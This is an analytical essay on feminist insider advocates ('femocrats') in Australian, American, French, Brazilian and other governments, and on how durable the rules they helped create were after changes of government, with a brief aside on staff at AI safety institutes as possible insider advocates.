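# Insider advocates in government and the durability of AI safety rules

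## Who insider advocates are and what it means for a rule to last

An insider advocate is an official who uses a government post to advance a cause that a movement outside government also pursues. The feminist officials of Australia are the best-studied case. A convenient starting date is 8 April 1973, when the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, appointed Elizabeth Reid, a 30-year-old philosophy teacher at the Australian National University, to his personal staff. In a press release now in the National Archives of Australia, Whitlam said she would advise him on domestic issues, "especially those bearing on the welfare of women", and named groups in which she had been active, including Women's Liberation and the Women's Electoral Lobby. According to the archive, she was the first adviser on women's affairs appointed by any government.

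Reid argued that someone should check every Cabinet submission for its effect on women. Men and women did different work, so a proposal on tax, tariffs or transport was unlikely to affect them equally. According to *Australia: The Fall of the Femocrat* (Sawer 2007), Whitlam accepted this argument and agreed that his department needed machinery to do the checking "on a continuing and official basis". Putting the work in the department mattered because a section of a department, unlike a personal adviser, normally stays when the prime minister leaves.

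Australians soon called officials like her "femocrats", a blend of "feminist" and "bureaucrat". A Publishers Weekly review of *Gender Shock* called it "a word of Australian coinage", though it is unclear who coined it. Dowse (2013), in *The femocrat factor*, recalled that the word caught on under Malcolm Fraser's government, which followed Whitlam's, and was at first "a term of rancorous abuse". She added that some people considered her the first femocrat. The word now simply means a feminist who works as a government official, often in a post that exists to advance women's interests. Scholars also use "institutional activist" or "movement insider" for the wider type, and Mazur and McBride (2023), in *Do feminist insiders matter?*, use "feminist insider activism", a term they trace back to research outside gender politics.

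The definition requires both a government post and commitment to a movement's cause, so it excludes several similar roles. A neutral expert supplies knowledge without pursuing the cause. For example, economic consultants hired by the Australian government estimated that domestic violence cost 8.1 billion Australian dollars and found that 98 per cent of the perpetrators were men. According to Sawer, the government held the report back. Women's groups could use such figures, but the consultants had only done a costing. A political appointee, such as a prime minister's speechwriter, serves the politician's programme, whatever it contains. A lobbyist has a cause but no government post. The Lone Fathers Association Australia, which campaigned on child support and family law, won two years of public funding in 1999, but its spokesmen were still not officials.

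Reid herself is a doubtful case. Whitlam chose her for his personal staff, which is a political appointee's position. She came from the movement and shared its aims, but she did not take its instructions. Dowse recalls that Reid had many critics in the movement, and that she opposed anti-discrimination legislation because it would be costly for the individual woman and would raise false hopes of what governments could do. She still counts as an insider advocate because the definition depends on what an official does with a post, not on how she got it. The way she was appointed is relevant to how long she could keep the post.

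### From women's offices to state feminism

A women's policy agency is a government office formally tasked with advancing the status and rights of women. The United States had one, the Women's Bureau, in 1920. Most of the others came after the 1975 United Nations conference in Mexico City, which called on governments to set them up. By Sawer's count, 165 countries had some kind of women's policy agency by 2004. Forester and Mazur (2024), in *Introduction to the roundtable*, warn against confusing these offices with state feminism, a process in which the offices play a central part.

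The Norwegian political scientist Helga Hernes introduced the term "state feminism" in 1987. She used it broadly, to cover public policies and rules as well as "the interplay between agitation from below and integration from above". She hoped this interplay would produce a woman-friendly state, which "would not force harder choices on women than on men" (quoted in Siim and Borchorst, *Women friendly welfare states revisited*). The idea is attractive but hard to test, because almost any welfare policy could count towards it.

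Dorothy McBride Stetson and Amy Mazur narrowed the term "state feminism" in their book *Comparative State Feminism* (1995). As Valiente (2007) explains in *Developing Countries and New Democracies Matter*, their definition requires a women's policy agency both to contribute to policies that reduce inequalities between the sexes and to give activists from the women's movement an opportunity to influence feminist policy. Stetson and Mazur studied mainly equal employment policy in 13 postindustrial countries and Poland. They found state feminism to some degree in every case except the women's organisation of the Polish communist state, so their criteria do little to distinguish between cases.

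The two scholars then founded a research network, which revised the criteria. The agency now had to get the movement's own demands into both the policy debate and the policy's content, and help people from the movement gain access to the discussion. McBride and Mazur (2007), in *State Feminism since the 1980s*, describe this as turning a loose label into a concept that researchers could use across countries. Under the revised criteria, the network found state feminism fairly often in debates on abortion, prostitution and political representation, and more rarely in those on job training. In general terms, state feminism is action by women's policy agencies that brings the women's movement's demands or participants into policymaking.

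One recent group of possible insider advocates works at AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and advise on the risks. Several have dropped "safety" from their names. Much of their work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it. The AI safety network consists of the researchers, funders, fellowships and campaign groups outside government that work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. An institute employee who came from this network and uses the post to advance its aims is an insider advocate, while a colleague who runs the same tests because it is their job is a neutral expert. Outsiders may find it hard to tell them apart.

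### Four things a rule can keep or lose

Valiente objected that the network's criteria cover whether an agency helped to form a policy, but not whether anyone then carried the policy out. The criteria also don't measure whether a rule lasts, so a rule can meet every criterion for state feminism in its first year and have no effect by its sixth.

Durability is the extent to which a rule or body keeps its existence, purpose, resources and practical application after a change of government. Existence is easy to check, since anyone can look up whether a statute is still in force. Checking the other three requires budgets, staff lists and enforcement records, as well as some knowledge of what the rule was like before the change. For example, if an office never fined anyone under its founders, a lack of fines under their successors is not a decline in enforcement. A durable rule can still be a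 bad one, and a new government may have good reasons for ending it.

An invented example shows how the four can differ. Suppose a parliament passes a law requiring every employer with more than 200 staff to report what it pays men and women. The aim is to narrow the pay gap. A Pay Reporting Office with 40 staff publishes the returns and fines firms that file false ones. Then a party that dislikes the law wins an election.

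The new government could repeal the law, which would visibly end all four at once. Or it could choose conversion, which means giving an existing body or rule a different purpose without abolishing it. For example, ministers might tell the office to use the same returns to advise firms on holding down their wage bills. The law, the staff and the money would remain, and firms would file their forms as before.

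Defunding is cruder, since an office with four staff in place of 40 can store the returns but cannot check them. Non-enforcement may not even show in the budget. If only the director can sign a fine, ministers can prevent fines by leaving the director's post vacant. A rule can also decay without anyone making a hostile decision. If firms move their cleaners and drivers to agencies with 150 employees each and parliament leaves the threshold at 200, the office will faithfully apply the law to a shrinking share of the workforce. Only repeal takes the law off the books, so a researcher who counted surviving statutes would record the other four outcomes as successes.

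### A device for comparing the causes

It helps to have one expression in which the different explanations for durability can meet. A new government undoes a rule when

G > L + M + A

where G is what the government expects to gain by undoing the rule, L is the procedural cost, M the political cost and A the administrative cost. This is a device for organising the argument and not a finding. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the units below are arbitrary.

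The durability of a rule or body depends on its legal form, the kind of instrument that establishes it. A minister can usually reverse a ministerial decision with a signature, and a new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order the same way. Undoing a regulation generally takes a formal procedure, and undoing a statute takes a vote in parliament.

M is the trouble that the movement and the rule's other beneficiaries can make. It tends to be larger where the movement is autonomous, meaning that it is organised and does not depend on the state or a political party for its money, leaders or agenda. Valiente reports that in developing countries and new democracies, activists who live on government contracts find it risky to protest against the authorities that pay them. Governments seem to take the potential for trouble into account. In Sawer's account, John Howard's government, which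 dismantled much of Australia's women's policy machinery after 1996, moved cautiously at first to see how the community would react.

Officials know how the rule works, and a government that wants to dismantle it needs their knowledge and cooperation. They can safely give unwelcome advice if they have secure careers, meaning that a new government cannot end or downgrade their employment because of their views or past affiliations.

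A sympathetic governing party enters through G, which for such a party is zero or negative.

In the pay law example, the new government might value repeal at 10. Repeal needs a vote in both chambers (L = 6), unions and women's groups will campaign against it (M = 3), and officials will be slow and unhelpful (A = 2). These obstacles total 11, more than the 10 the government would gain, so the law stays. If the previous government had set up the scheme by ministerial decision, L would be 1 and the total 6, so the new government would end it.

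But the government has options other than repeal, each with its own gain and costs. Cutting the office to four staff gives the government most of what it wanted, say a gain of 8. L falls to 1 because Parliament has to pass a budget anyway, M falls to 2 because a budget line is hard to campaign on, and A stays at 2. The costs are now 5, less than the gain, so the government cuts the office and leaves the statute in force. In this example, the statute changed how the government attacked the rule but did little to protect it. A movement that had people who read budgets, and could raise M to 6, would have saved the rule, because the costs would then be 9.

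The arithmetic is a simplification. The three costs depend on one another. A movement often learns of a quiet cut because an official mentions it, so a loss of secure careers can lower M as well as A. A rule that nobody has ever applied has few defenders, a point Valiente takes from Mazur's work on France, where policies that were not implemented created no network of people with an interest in them. Failure to update does not fit the inequality, because the government does nothing and the cost falls on whoever wants the rule updated.

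### Why credit is hard to assign

When a rule that insider advocates worked for lasts, the advocates may not be the reason, because governments that hire advocates usually already favour the rules they want. According to the Victorian Government's *Elizabeth Reid AO*, the panel that selected Reid chose her for her commitment to women as well as her intellectual ability. A government that chooses advisers for their commitment might well have passed much the same measures on someone else's advice. Valiente finds broad agreement in the literature that left or progressive parties in power tend to help women's agencies, with important exceptions.

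The other causes also tend to occur together. Sawer cites a comparison of 36 democracies in which Australia and Canada had the most comprehensive policies on violence against women, and the explanation offered was a strong women's movement combined with effective machinery inside government. That may be right, but it does not tell us what either would have achieved alone. The movement is also not a fully separate cause, because agencies often fund it. Australia's Office of the Status of Women, for example, helped to fund the creation of a national association of immigrant women in 1986. If an office later takes up the demands of a group it helped to found, a researcher could record that as the movement influencing the state or as the reverse.

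Even a single decision can be hard to credit to one group. Dowse recalls that a plan for women's units in key departments went to Whitlam for his signature on the day he lost office in 1975, and that Fraser's conservative government took it up. The femocrats, Labor, the conservatives and the women's movement could each claim credit for those units.

Most of the evidence also does not measure durability, because the leading definitions of state feminism are based on whether a policy was adopted and who had a say in it. This may explain a result Valiente calls "amazing": with a partial exception, the studies of postindustrial countries did not find that an agency's budget and staff made a significant difference to its effectiveness, whereas research on the rest of the world usually treats the lack of both as a chronic problem. A few well-placed people can get a clause into a bill, but applying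 it for ten years takes an office, and a study that ends with adoption would miss the need for one.

Changes of government offer better evidence, because a party that did not hire the advocates then inherits their rules. But a sympathetic government may put the rules it cares about most into statute and leave the rest to ministerial decision. If the statutes then last longer, the reason could be their legal form or the effort that went into them from the start.

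## What advocates inside government can do to make rules

Insider advocates can seldom make a rule on their own authority. Ministers sign regulations, parliaments pass statutes and judges interpret both. Advocates have to influence these people, in ways that range from mentioning a problem in a meeting to choosing which complaints an agency pursues.

Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where two laws come up repeatedly. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work, including sex discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. Title IX, passed in 1972, bans sex discrimination in education programs that receive federal money.

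### The tools and where they fail

An official can raise an issue without any legal power, but needs access to someone who makes decisions or, on an advisory board, permission to publish. In France, women's policy agencies had gender quotas for electoral lists on their agenda by the mid-1970s. The subject was then marginal among the mostly radical women's groups outside government, according to *Movement Institutions* (Bereni and Revillard, 2018). France passed its first gender parity laws about 25 years later, in 1999 and 2000. Raising an issue doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, and colleagues may not take it seriously. Lee Ann Banaszak notes in *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* (2010) that feminists inside the early EEOC struggled to be heard because their colleagues gave more weight to the claims of African Americans and other ethnic minorities.

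Drafting is more powerful, because whoever writes a text settles most of its details. To draft a text, an advocate needs a post in the department responsible for it, and a regulation also needs a statute that authorises it. In her 2010 review of Banaszak's book, Jo Freeman credits feminist officials with writing many of the American laws and regulations that benefited women in the early 1970s, while outside feminists and members of Congress promoted them. Some officials kept quiet about their views and slipped small changes into existing rules. American officials also drafted disability regulations in the 1970s. Officials who write cabinet papers similarly influence which options ministers see.

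But others can contest a draft. When Yvette Roudy, France's minister of women's rights from 1981, proposed that public health insurance pay for abortions, the traditionalist family movement lobbied the secretary of state for the family for more conservative measures. In the United States, the National Collegiate Athletic Association campaigned to exempt profitable men's sports from Title IX, which slowed the regulation and so delayed enforcement.

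An official can also try to make other departments report on how their policies affect the cause. A women's office has no authority over the treasury or the transport department, so the order has to come from someone who does, usually the prime minister, the cabinet or parliament. Reid needed Whitlam's agreement for her checks on Cabinet submissions. The later Women's Budget Statement, in which Australian departments reported how their spending affected women, needed similar backing. Even then, a department can reply that its policy affects everyone equally, and a small office may not have the staff to argue. Bereni and Revillard describe French agencies with few resources and low status that had to fight to involve other departments at all.

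Funding outside groups requires a budget and the power to award grants. Roudy's ministry gave many feminist associations regular funding and brought their representatives together several times a year, for example to prepare for United Nations conferences. Briefing a group requires only information, so superiors find it harder to prevent, although officials who leak confidential papers may lose their jobs. Banaszak argues that information moves more freely between members of one movement than between a movement and its political allies, who share it when it suits them.

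Both methods depend on a capable group to help. In 1970 Bernice Sandler, working with the Women's Equity Action League, began filing federal complaints about sex discrimination in education. She knew the field but admitted she was politically naive. According to Boschert, Arvonne Fraser, a congressman's wife, invited Sandler to speak to a discussion group of political wives and staffers, and they and others then founded the League's Washington chapter. Grants can also make a group reluctant to criticise the government.

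Court cases let officials bypass their superiors, because a ruling binds an agency whether or not its leaders agree with it. Feminist lawyers in the American government could not represent plaintiffs openly, but according to Freeman, they identified issues worth litigating, referred plaintiffs and wrote briefs, and this work shaped many early decisions on employment discrimination. The method needs a law that people can sue under, a willing plaintiff, and judges who agree at every level of appeal. In 1983 a federal judge ruled that the State of Washington had discriminated against employees in mainly female jobs by paying them significantly less. *Comparable Worth* (Freeman, 1984) reported that the decision brought the issue to national attention. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1985.

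Finally, officials who handle complaints can steer enforcement by choosing which cases to pursue first and how to read unclear provisions, if their superiors leave them that discretion. Freeman (1991) reports that the early EEOC's leaders regarded the ban on sex discrimination as a "fluke" and tried to ignore it, although a third of early complaints concerned it. Woodward argues in *Making Rights Work* that the agency's routine delays and denials led feminists to form the National Organization for Women (NOW), which then got some of the agency's decisions reversed.

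In December 1967 NOW picketed the EEOC for letting employers advertise jobs in separate columns for men and women. The *Washington Post* printed a photograph of one picketer, Mary Eastwood, with a caption that omitted her government job. Banaszak found that many of the others, perhaps most, were also upper-level federal employees. The organisers and protesters worked at the Departments of Justice, Labor and the Navy and at the Central Intelligence Agency. Some officials helped plan the protest but stayed away because they feared their supervisors.

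### Feminists in the American federal government

Banaszak studied people like Eastwood from the Kennedy administration to the Clinton administration. Ahrens (2013), in *Rezension des Buches The women's movement inside and outside the state*, a German review, describes how she chose them. They had to have worked for the federal government and taken an active, sustained part in the women's movement. Archival records or two other activists had to confirm their part in the movement. Banaszak started with a few known activists, asked them for more names and added people she found in the archives. She interviewed 40 insiders and used movement documents, personal papers and oral histories.

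Of the 40 interviewees, 20 per cent entered federal service before 1961, 70 per cent between 1961 and 1981, and 10 per cent later. So at least eight were in government before the movement revived in the mid-1960s. More must have arrived before it peaked, but the 1961–1981 group covers too long a period to tell how many.

In Banaszak's account, a small network of officials already in government helped to create the women's movement, whereas scholars usually assume that a movement grows outside government first and gets its people in later. Bereni (2011), in *The Unobtrusive Action of Femocrats*, explains that these women met through professional associations and that several served on the Presidential Commission on the Status of Women, set up in 1961. They later used their information and contacts to help start NOW in 1966. Banaszak distinguishes officials who were already activists when they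 joined the government from feminists who became active only after joining and from officials who took up the cause while in the job.

She also found insiders throughout the government, often outside the offices that dealt with women, though two-thirds of them worked in a women's policy office at some point, according to Freeman's review. An official might spend years at the Labor Department and only a few in a women's office. Researchers who study only women's policy agencies would still miss much of what these officials did elsewhere.

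Banaszak traces several policies to the insiders' work. Haas (2011), reviewing the book, lists equal employment, equality in education (particularly Title IX) and attention to women in foreign development policy. Freeman adds that the insiders were active on child care, abortion and violence against women.

It is harder to tell how much credit the insiders deserve. Brookings (2017) presents Title IX as the product of a wider cultural shift and notes that it passed with little debate. Bella Abzug, then a member of Congress, recalled of the 1972 sex discrimination provisions, "There was no opposition." If she was right, the statute would probably have passed without much help from officials. They more plausibly influenced the regulation, where details mattered and the sports lobby did resist. Banaszak's method also cannot show how often insiders succeed, because she looked for committed activists,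 partly by asking other activists, and officials who tried once and gave up would be hard to find that way. Ahrens asks whether such activism is possible only in a large and fairly anonymous federal bureaucracy.

### How an office can train its own advocates

Bereni's main criticism is that Banaszak's book concentrates on individuals and neglects the offices they worked in. She and Anne Revillard argue, based on their studies of French women's policy agencies since the 1960s, that an office can itself be part of the movement.

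The first French agency, the Women's Labor Committee of 1965, consisted mostly of the heads of women's organisations. Roudy's ministry also recruited from the movement. A former member of its administrative service, the Women's Rights and Equality Service, told the researchers that "almost everybody" there had been in the feminist movement. By the 1990s, the service was hiring more permanent civil servants with general administrative backgrounds and no history of activism, and for a time a man headed it.

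Advocacy persisted because recruitment was not its only source. Bereni and Revillard found that several of the new recruits had their first serious exposure to feminism at the service. They learned it as a body of expertise, through the reports and arguments they needed for their work, and often came to share the convictions behind it. Those who resisted generally transferred to other departments. Former staff still held feminist beliefs after they moved elsewhere in government. The activists also often became less ideological and relied more on expertise.

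This evidence could also be explained by who joined the service and who left. The service offered poor career prospects, and interviewees said that people needed some "other" motivation to work there, so some recruits may already have been sympathetic when they arrived. If the unsympathetic ones then left, the remaining staff would look converted even if the office had changed nobody's mind. Former staff kept their feminist beliefs, but people who were sympathetic from the start would have kept theirs too. The researchers don't report how many people changed their views.

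Bereni and Revillard attribute the effect to two conditions: the women's policy agencies kept close links with outside groups, through funding and joint work on policy, and they had some freedom within the bureaucracy, partly because other officials considered them unimportant. This low status made it hard to influence other departments, but it also meant that fewer people interfered. Bereni and Revillard accept that not every such agency works this way, and they cite Australia's later retrenchment as a sign that these offices are vulnerable.

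### Affirmative action and comparable worth

Neither the American nor the French interviews can separate the influence of insiders from that of outside organisations. Santoro and McGuire (1997) tried to do this statistically in *Social-Movement Insiders*. They studied "institutional activists", whom they define as movement participants who hold formal government positions and pursue the movement's goals through ordinary bureaucratic channels.

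Their data covered two policies in the American states. Affirmative action, which the civil rights movement pursued, aims to increase the hiring and promotion of groups that employers have excluded. Comparable worth, which the women's movement pursued, means equal pay for different jobs of equal value. For example, if a job evaluation gave a state's secretaries and mechanics the same score, the state would have to pay them the same. Santoro and McGuire used regression analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to see whether insiders or outside organisations were associated with more comprehensive policies.

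Outside organisations were decisive for affirmative action, where insiders were not important, but insiders were important for comparable worth and outside organisations were not decisive.

One explanation is that comparable worth is technical. It requires comparing jobs across a state's pay system, which officials understand better than most campaigners. Another is that the two policies belonged to different movements. Banaszak argues that in the 1960s the women's movement had more activists inside the federal government than the civil rights movement had, because exclusion from society had kept African Americans largely out of government jobs. If the same was true in the states, insiders may have contributed little to affirmative action because there were few of them. A comparison of only two policies can't show which explanation is right.

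"Formal positions in government" could also include elected legislators, who have powers that civil servants lack. Later research suggests that legislators matter for pay equity policy. Reese and Handley (2017) found that several states evaluated pay equity laws in the 1990s but passed nothing major, and that nine states had passed such laws since 2000. In their exploratory analysis, the share of women in the legislature and the state's political culture both appeared to have some effect.

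### The co-optation objection

Many scholars of social movements have held that a movement loses its force when its members enter government, a process they call co-optation. Officials moderate their demands, they argue, because they must be acceptable to colleagues and answer to ministers. Political leaders can also dismiss people who remain too outspoken. President Jimmy Carter appointed a record number of women to senior jobs, but he fired Bella Abzug as co-chair of his National Advisory Committee on Women (Potter 2012).

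Hester Eisenstein (1996) replied in *Inside Agitators* with evidence from Australia. She drew on first-hand accounts and had herself been a femocrat in the education department and the equal employment office of New South Wales. Part of her case is that the femocrats put child care and domestic violence on the mainstream political agenda and won major legislative reforms. She also argued that officials can be accountable to both a government and a movement. In Bereni and Revillard's summary, femocrats answered first to the government, but most of the early ones came from the women's movement, kept their ties to it and felt answerable to it as well.

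No rule enforced that second kind of accountability. It rested on personal ties, which a later generation of career officials might not have, and activists often suspected femocrats of putting the bureaucracy first. Abers and Tatagiba's *Institutional Activism* studied activists working on women's health inside the Brazilian bureaucracy and found that their ties to the movement brought them obstacles as well as resources.

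Banaszak disputes the assumption that people who enter government are moderates or become moderate there. About a third of her interviewees said they sought radical change, and some became activists only after they joined the government. Several used confrontational methods, including lawsuits that challenged the state's own practices. During Ronald Reagan's presidency, some officials used their expertise to give feminist organisations arguments against policies the officials were supposed to defend. Such conduct is hard to reconcile with the idea that government had co-opted them, but it raises the objection that unelected officials were working against the policies of an elected president.

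These replies show that co-optation is not inevitable, but not that it is rare, because Banaszak chose people for their sustained activism and would have missed those who lost interest in the cause. Ahrens adds that the book leaves unclear what made someone a radical feminist. The French activists who moved from ideology towards expertise did change roughly as the objection predicts, though they kept their convictions.

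Banaszak's insiders were mostly white, middle-class and highly educated, and many were lawyers. She acknowledges that insiders do not represent the whole movement, and that this affects which policies governments adopt. An official can be completely loyal to the cause and still pursue the version of it that suits people like herself.

### What remains when the official leaves

An advocate's tools differ in how much they leave for others to use. A successor can ignore an issue that the advocate raised, unless a published report helps campaigners keep raising it. Discretion over how to handle complaints passes to the next person in the post, who may choose not to act on them. Grants can leave behind organisations that survive on other funding. In France, Roudy's ministry supported feminist associations through the 1980s, when street protest had declined, and feminist groups outside government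 mobilised again in the 1990s.

An office with permanent staff can continue the work. Before Roudy, French ministers for women had relied on personal advisers. She created administrative services with premises, a small budget and civil servants, which gave women's rights a more stable place in the government. This proved useful after the first parity laws, when outside women's organisations turned to other matters but the women's policy agencies kept pressing and secured a series of laws that extended and strengthened the quotas.

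A written rule can help people who have never met the official who drafted it. Students at Yale who wanted to act against sexual harassment by male faculty went to lawyers at the New Haven Law Collective. Together they discovered that Title IX required schools to have an internal grievance process for sex discrimination complaints (Reynolds, Armstrong and Levitsky 2023). The students sued, arguing that Yale's procedure was inadequate for sexual harassment complaints. Judge Arthur Latimer accepted that a professor who demands sex in exchange for academic benefits is discriminating by sex, and the ruling led universities to write harassment policies and procedures.

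## Whether rules depend on a sympathetic party staying in power

Governments usually hire insider advocates because they like the advocates' cause, so it is natural to suspect that the advocates succeed only while that government lasts. This suspicion combines the claim that advocates need a sympathetic party to get a rule made with the claim that the rule survives only while that party stays in office.

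A governing party controls several things that advocates need. Its ministers decide which officials they see and whose advice reaches cabinet. It sets the office's budget and appoints its head, who may come from the movement or oppose it. It also decides which bills get time in parliament, so a government with no interest in a subject can block an amendment by never scheduling it. When the party loses an election, its opponents gain all these powers at once, and an office can lose its influence before its legal basis changes.

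Valiente adds that in developing countries and new democracies, frequent changes of government do harm whichever party wins. They bring frequent changes of director, and staff who fear for their jobs lose motivation. A coalition struggling to survive also has little attention to spare for gender equality.

### Policy debates in 13 democracies

The largest test of the claim about making rules is McBride and Mazur's *The Politics of State Feminism* (2010), which covers 13 postindustrial democracies from the 1960s to the early 2000s. The book completes the work of the research network that refined the definition of state feminism.

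The network studied individual policy debates instead of whole countries, because politics can differ as much between abortion and job training as between two nations. In each country, researchers were to choose three debates each on job training, abortion, prostitution and political representation, plus one "hot issue" of national importance that was not mainly about gender. That would make 169 debates if every country covered everything. According to *Applications to Non-Western Countries*, an RNGS page describing the network's projects, the final dataset has 130 observations and 108 variables. The network checked the coding on 22 debates and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.762. Kappa measures agreement between coders, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so this is a respectable score.

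The researchers judged success by whether the state let the movement's representatives into the decision and whether the resulting policy matched the movement's goals. They coded the women's policy agency separately, as an "insider" if it took up the movement's goals and got the participants to discuss the issue in terms of gender, and as "symbolic" if it did neither.

McBride and Mazur found that women's movements often won both access and policy, but that no single factor consistently explained this success. They considered support from the left, the movement's own resources, an open political system and an alliance with a women's policy agency. Neither left support nor administrative resources predicted how effective the agencies were. Most agencies sided with the movement, and they mattered chiefly when the usual advantages, such as a supportive governing majority, were missing. This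 is almost the reverse of the claim that insiders succeed only under a friendly party.

Parties can still matter under this finding, because a left-wing government can help in many debates without being necessary or sufficient in all of them. This is compatible with Valiente's summary of the wider literature. The data follow each debate only until the government decides, so we cannot use them to determine whether the next government kept the policy.

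The period also matters. Forester and Mazur write that women's policy agencies have since become targets for extreme right and anti-democratic movements. A conservative government has little reason to attack a women's office it regards as a minor expense, but one that campaigned against the office has promised its voters that it will attack it.

Other researchers give more weight to what governments provide. *Successful Gender Ministries* (Mcloughlin, 2012), a research review, found some consensus that the success of gender ministries depends on capacity, resources, political commitment and their position within government. A governing party supplies most of these.

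### Left and right governments in Latin America

Left-wing parties governed more than half of Latin America between 1999 and 2016. *Governance Models of Gender Policy Machineries under Left and Right Governments* (Rodríguez Gustá, Madera and Caminotti, 2017) uses this period to compare women's policy agencies in 17 countries. It draws on laws, equality plans, official reports and 75 interviews.

The researchers expected left governments, which had won more than one term and had growing economies, to build agencies with strong administrative procedures and real participation by women's groups. They expected right-wing governments to build "ceremonial" agencies, which have neither the tools to carry out policy nor much contact with the women's movement. The table shows what the researchers found at the end of the period.

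| Type of agency | Left governments | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong procedures and active participation | Brazil | None |
| Strong procedures, little real participation | Chile | Mexico |
| Participation, weak procedures | Bolivia, Venezuela | None |
| Some of each | El Salvador, Uruguay | Colombia, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Guatemala, Panama, Peru |
| Ceremonial | Argentina, Ecuador, Nicaragua | Honduras |

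Three of the nine left governments had ceremonial agencies, compared with one of the eight others. Argentina is the most striking case, because it was fairly rich and the left had governed it for 13 years. Its women's council was part of the social development ministry, which focused on class-based redistribution and gave little attention to women's rights. In 2010 the government changed "Woman" to "Women" in the council's name to reflect the variety of women's lives, but gave the council no extra resources.

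In Mexico, by contrast, a right-wing government supported the creation of the National Women's Institute in 2001 and gave it a larger budget than its predecessor had. By 2016 almost every federal secretariat had a gender unit.

The left did do better on participation, with women's groups taking part most independently under the left governments of Brazil and Bolivia. In Venezuela, the agency mobilised poorer women who supported the regime but was not necessarily responsive to its critics. Rodríguez Gustá and colleagues conclude that the type of left party and the state's existing capacity to plan mattered along with ideology. With 17 countries and so many possible causes, this is a plausible interpretation, not a strong statistical result.

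### Brazil before and after the Workers' Party

Brazil had the best agency in that comparison, and the claim about keeping rules also looks most convincing there. *Burocracia sem mulher fica pela metade* (roughly, "bureaucracy without women is only half complete"; Belançon, 2026) reviews research on feminists in the Brazilian state since military rule ended in 1985. It identifies two fundamental factors in their success: the political direction of governments, above all the national one, and the strategies women devised to gain access.

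A 1985 law created a National Council for Women's Rights, which campaigned to include women's demands in the new constitution. Women in the constituent assembly proposed 30 amendments, and the 1988 constitution incorporated many of the movement's demands, though not those on sexual and reproductive rights. The council declined quickly once the political climate turned against it, but the clauses outlasted its influence.

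Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the left-wing Workers' Party became president of Brazil in 2003 and created a Secretariat for Women's Policies with a direct link to his office. Its director gained ministerial rank in 2010. Progress was slow even with a friendly party in power. According to Rodríguez Gustá and colleagues, gender equality did not become a theme throughout the government's multi-year spending plan until the 2013–2015 version, which assigned 34 programmes to 33 ministries.

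The decline was much faster. Between October 2015 and January 2019, governments issued six legal instruments that moved the secretariat or changed the ministry above it. Some moves never took full effect before the next one. Federal auditors reported in 2019 that this reorganisation had left the secretariat short of money and technical staff, and that the government had not ratified the national plan for women's policy.

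Jair Bolsonaro, an openly anti-feminist president, kept the secretariat when he took office in 2019 but put it in a new Ministry of Women, the Family and Human Rights under Damares Alves, a conservative evangelical pastor. Activists from Christian and anti-abortion organisations took posts that feminists had held. This was conversion, even though a full ministry now had "Women" in its name. By August 2019 the secretariat had also spent nothing from its budget for the Casas da Mulher Brasileira, centres that bring together services for women who have suffered violence.

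Lula returned to office in 2023 with a separate Ministry of Women and a minister who had long worked for feminist causes inside government. The sequence fits the claim well, except that the first of the six changes came from Dilma Rousseff, Lula's successor from the same party, who merged the women's ministry with those for racial equality and human rights. Belançon cites research that describes Rousseff's government as more technocratic than Lula's and less open to movements' demands.

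The party in power also affected the offices more than the laws. The secretariat had helped to bring about the Maria da Penha Law of 2006 against domestic violence, and the law stayed in force under Bolsonaro. A government can, however, neglect the services that make such a law useful. Some local officials whom Belançon interviewed dropped words associated with gender from their projects and presented the projects as work against violence, which conservative superiors found easier to accept.

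### Australia and Canada

Australia allows more comparisons because it has had more changes of government since it created its women's office. In 1977 Fraser's conservative government moved the office from Whitlam's old department, where it had begun as a section, to the Department of Home Affairs. Its head, Dowse, resigned. After Labor returned to power in 1983, Bob Hawke's government moved it back and named it the Office of the Status of Women. In 2004 Howard's government moved it out again, to the Department of Family and Community Services, and renamed it the Office for Women.

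The office's location affects how easily it can see other departments' plans. The prime minister's department routinely reads cabinet submissions. A unit in a families department has to ask for them, and its own minister may have little interest in what the treasury is doing. The move also suggests that policy for women is a branch of policy for families, a view Reid had argued against in 1973.

Until 2007, the office's standing changed with the party in power, and Sawer's phrase for the outcome under Howard, "the fall of the femocrat", seems fair. But after Labor won that year, it left the office in the families department for six years. Tony Abbott, a conservative, moved it back to the prime minister's department in 2013.

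The record of the Women's Budget Statement is also mixed. Hawke's government introduced it in 1984, making Australia a pioneer of gender budgeting. Howard's government dropped the full version in 1996. Labor later published a shorter version, which Abbott's government dropped in 2014. Scott Morrison's conservative government revived the statement in 2021, a few weeks after large protests over sexual assault and harassment, including in Parliament. Labor kept and expanded it after winning in 2022.

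Workplace equality law has been more stable. In 1986 Labor passed an act that required private employers with at least 100 staff to run affirmative action programmes for women and report on them. Business groups disliked the reporting, and Howard's government had the votes and the time to repeal the act. Instead, in 1999 it passed a milder replacement that dropped "affirmative action" from the title and eased the reporting duties. Labor replaced that in 2012 with the Workplace Gender Equality Act, under which employers report on standard indicators, including pay. The next conservative government reviewed the reporting requirements but kept the system.

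The duty on employers therefore survived two long periods of conservative government, although it lost part of its purpose and practical force in 1999. The office and the budget statement depended much more on who was prime minister.

Canada's Conservatives took office under Stephen Harper in 2006 without a majority in the House of Commons, so a bill abolishing Status of Women Canada, the federal women's agency, would have been hard to pass, but the government could weaken the agency without legislation. Within the year it announced that it would cut the agency's administrative budget by 5 million Canadian dollars and close 12 of its 16 regional offices. It also removed "equality" from the stated goals of the agency's grant programme and stopped paying for advocacy.

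Harper's government kept the agency but greatly weakened its ability to support a movement that might criticise the government. In both Canada and Australia, ministers could do most of the damage by administrative decision, and the office still existed when a more sympathetic party returned to power. In 2018 Justin Trudeau's Liberals made the Canadian agency a full department by statute.

### How often a new majority ends old programmes

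Women's offices may be unusual, because few other policies divide parties in this way. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) examines the same question for US federal programmes in general. It tracks when Congress ended, restructured or cut each of the 2,059 domestic programmes it established between 1971 and 2003, and finds that all three were common. Congress was most likely to take these steps when its partisan make-up differed substantially from that of the Congress that had passed the programme.

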